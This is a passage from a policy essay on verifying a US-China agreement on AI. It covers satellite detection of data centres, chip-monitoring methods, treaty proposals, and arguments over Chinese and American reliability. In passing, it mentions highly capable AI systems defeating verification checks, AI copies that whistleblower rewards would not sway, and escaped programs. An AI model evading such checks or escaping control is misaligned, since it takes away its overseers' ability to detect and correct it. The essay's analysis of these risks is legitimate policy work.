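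Satellites can find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that size, the cooling equipment looks out of place on a small building. A centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. The threshold rests mainly on that test, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden centre with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

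How much a hidden data centre matters depends on the agreement's limit. Four proposals for an international agreement would ban training runs above levels that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. If each H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a hidden centre with 10,000 of them would break the lowest limit in about three days but would need about eight years to break the highest. With 100,000 chips, it would break the highest limit in less than ten months. A high limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it allows much more powerful models, and better training methods will increase what can be built under the same limit.

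Inspectors who have found a data centre must then work out what its chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six separate ways to check:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
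- ordinary intelligence work

Governments could start on the last three quickly. The other three would give more direct evidence, but nobody has yet built and tested versions that could withstand a determined state. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design that would record a timestamped fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. If inspectors later asked, the owner would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. This would let a government check for undeclared work without reading all the data as it passed.

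To deal with the missing technology, a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would gather chips in declared centres under continuous monitoring and require owners to switch off chips if inspectors could not tell what they were doing. No government has adopted it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart list tools that engineers would have to start developing early to have them ready when governments wanted them. They also warn that it may be very hard to build checks that a highly capable AI system could not defeat.

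AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments do not need to wait for verification technology. It proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. This would probably catch most cheating at those companies. But it resembles the "anytime, anywhere" inspections that Washington once demanded of Moscow and then decided it could not accept at home. Governments might agree to it if they were frightened enough of AI, but for now they are still arguing over who has copied whose models.

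Limits on research would be the hardest to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half the methods behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Inspectors could not realistically find so few chips. Scher thinks they would do better watching people, since perhaps only tens of thousands have the skills to advance the field. He suggests rewards for whistleblowers, asylum for their families and resident auditors like the inspectors at American nuclear power plants. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, and rewards would not induce copies of a program to report violations.

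### The case against signing

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advised him to talk but not sign anything. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, bases its warning on two agreements. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships until Japan abandoned it in 1934, leaving the other navies with fleets they had designed around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the 1972 biological weapons ban while violating it. R Street thinks AI combines both dangers because it has no measure equivalent to naval tonnage. A model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do, and permitted research looks much like forbidden research.

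The naval treaty is weaker evidence than R Street suggests. Coe and Vaynman count it as a partial success because governments spent less on large warships for more than a decade. It needed no inspectors, since battleships under construction are hard to hide. Japan also left openly, and the required two years' notice gave the other governments time to respond. Large data centres are the closest AI equivalent to battleships, so a limit on their size might work similarly for a while.

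The germ weapons example is much stronger. It also shows that the model at the start of this section counts what a cheat gains but omits what the faithful side loses before it discovers the cheating. If that loss could be decisive, a government should not sign a promise it cannot check. The best reply is to limit unverified agreements to promises whose secret breach the faithful side could survive. Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons met that test, but an unverifiable ban on training advanced models would not. R Street itself supports crisis channels, voluntary norms and efforts to reach consensus on military AI, so its position allows much of the useful work.

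A National Institute for Public Policy paper (July 2026) objects to treating AI as a weapon at all. It argues that counting and capping AI makes little sense because AI is a general-purpose technology and the rivalry is over chips, factories and talent. It adds that China is behind and would benefit from slowing everyone else down. This is a good argument against a general cap on AI, but not against narrow promises, such as warning a rival about an escaped program, which leave both countries' industries free to compete.

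McGuire's objection is specific to China. He says that Beijing has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments, that it would probably break any agreement limiting its AI, and that such an agreement would be impossible to verify. He also thinks Chinese leaders lack the sense of shared danger that the Cuban missile crisis gave Washington and Moscow. He wants to tighten chip controls until the American lead, which he put at eight months, grows to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then, he argues, have more reason to accept limits and to fear that superior American AI would catch it cheating.

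The 2015 cyber theft pledge gives him some support, although the number of Chinese break-ins did stay lower for about two years. But his solution relies on detection that he considers impossible today, and it would take longer than an agreement on incidents. Pressure could also make a later freeze less stable. In Gan's example, a freeze that preserves the shares of control over the technology that each country would get from a race lasts about 19 months if those shares are equal. It lasts less than three months if the leader would get 60 per cent, because the weaker country has less to gain by keeping its word. A larger lead gives Washington more time to respond to Chinese cheating, but it also makes China less content with an agreement that keeps it behind.

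### Promises that outlast a president

Chinese officials have reason to doubt the United States too. A reader's comment on Geopolitechs argued that China should not accept agreements that Americans could not guarantee "against a shift in political leadership". The commenter may not be Chinese, but Xi had complained to Biden in Lima that the United States says one thing and does another. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement that Obama's government had made with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. Even when verification shows that a partner is complying, a new president can still withdraw.

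Suppose that, in the model, Beijing has a discount factor of 0.9 but thinks there is a one-in-three chance in each period that Washington will abandon the agreement for its own reasons. Beijing's effective discount factor then falls to 0.6, because it expects only a two-thirds chance that the agreement will survive each period. In the modest-gain example, the chance of discovery needed to deter Beijing from cheating rises from 0.11 to 0.67. Doubt about American reliability therefore makes Chinese cheating more likely, even if Chinese leaders are no less honest than before.

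Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, is more hopeful about political change. If a government is 90 per cent sure that its rival would cheat, it will not negotiate. A new leader or a political crisis may lower that estimate to 50 per cent, which makes an agreement worth trying. In December 1986 Soviet advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in Congress, and a year later the two countries signed the missile treaty. Trump's loss of Congress in November 2026 might make Beijing reconsider its assumptions in the same way. But Vaynman finds that governments that have long expected cheating take this risk only with a high level of monitoring. Her argument supports negotiating through a change of president, but not relying on promises alone.

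The best protection for an agreement without inspectors is to choose steps that bring benefits before the next US election. Washington and Beijing could trade information in stages, each sharing its next item only after receiving the other's last one. If a US president ended the exchange, Beijing could still use any method for testing dangerous models that it had already received.
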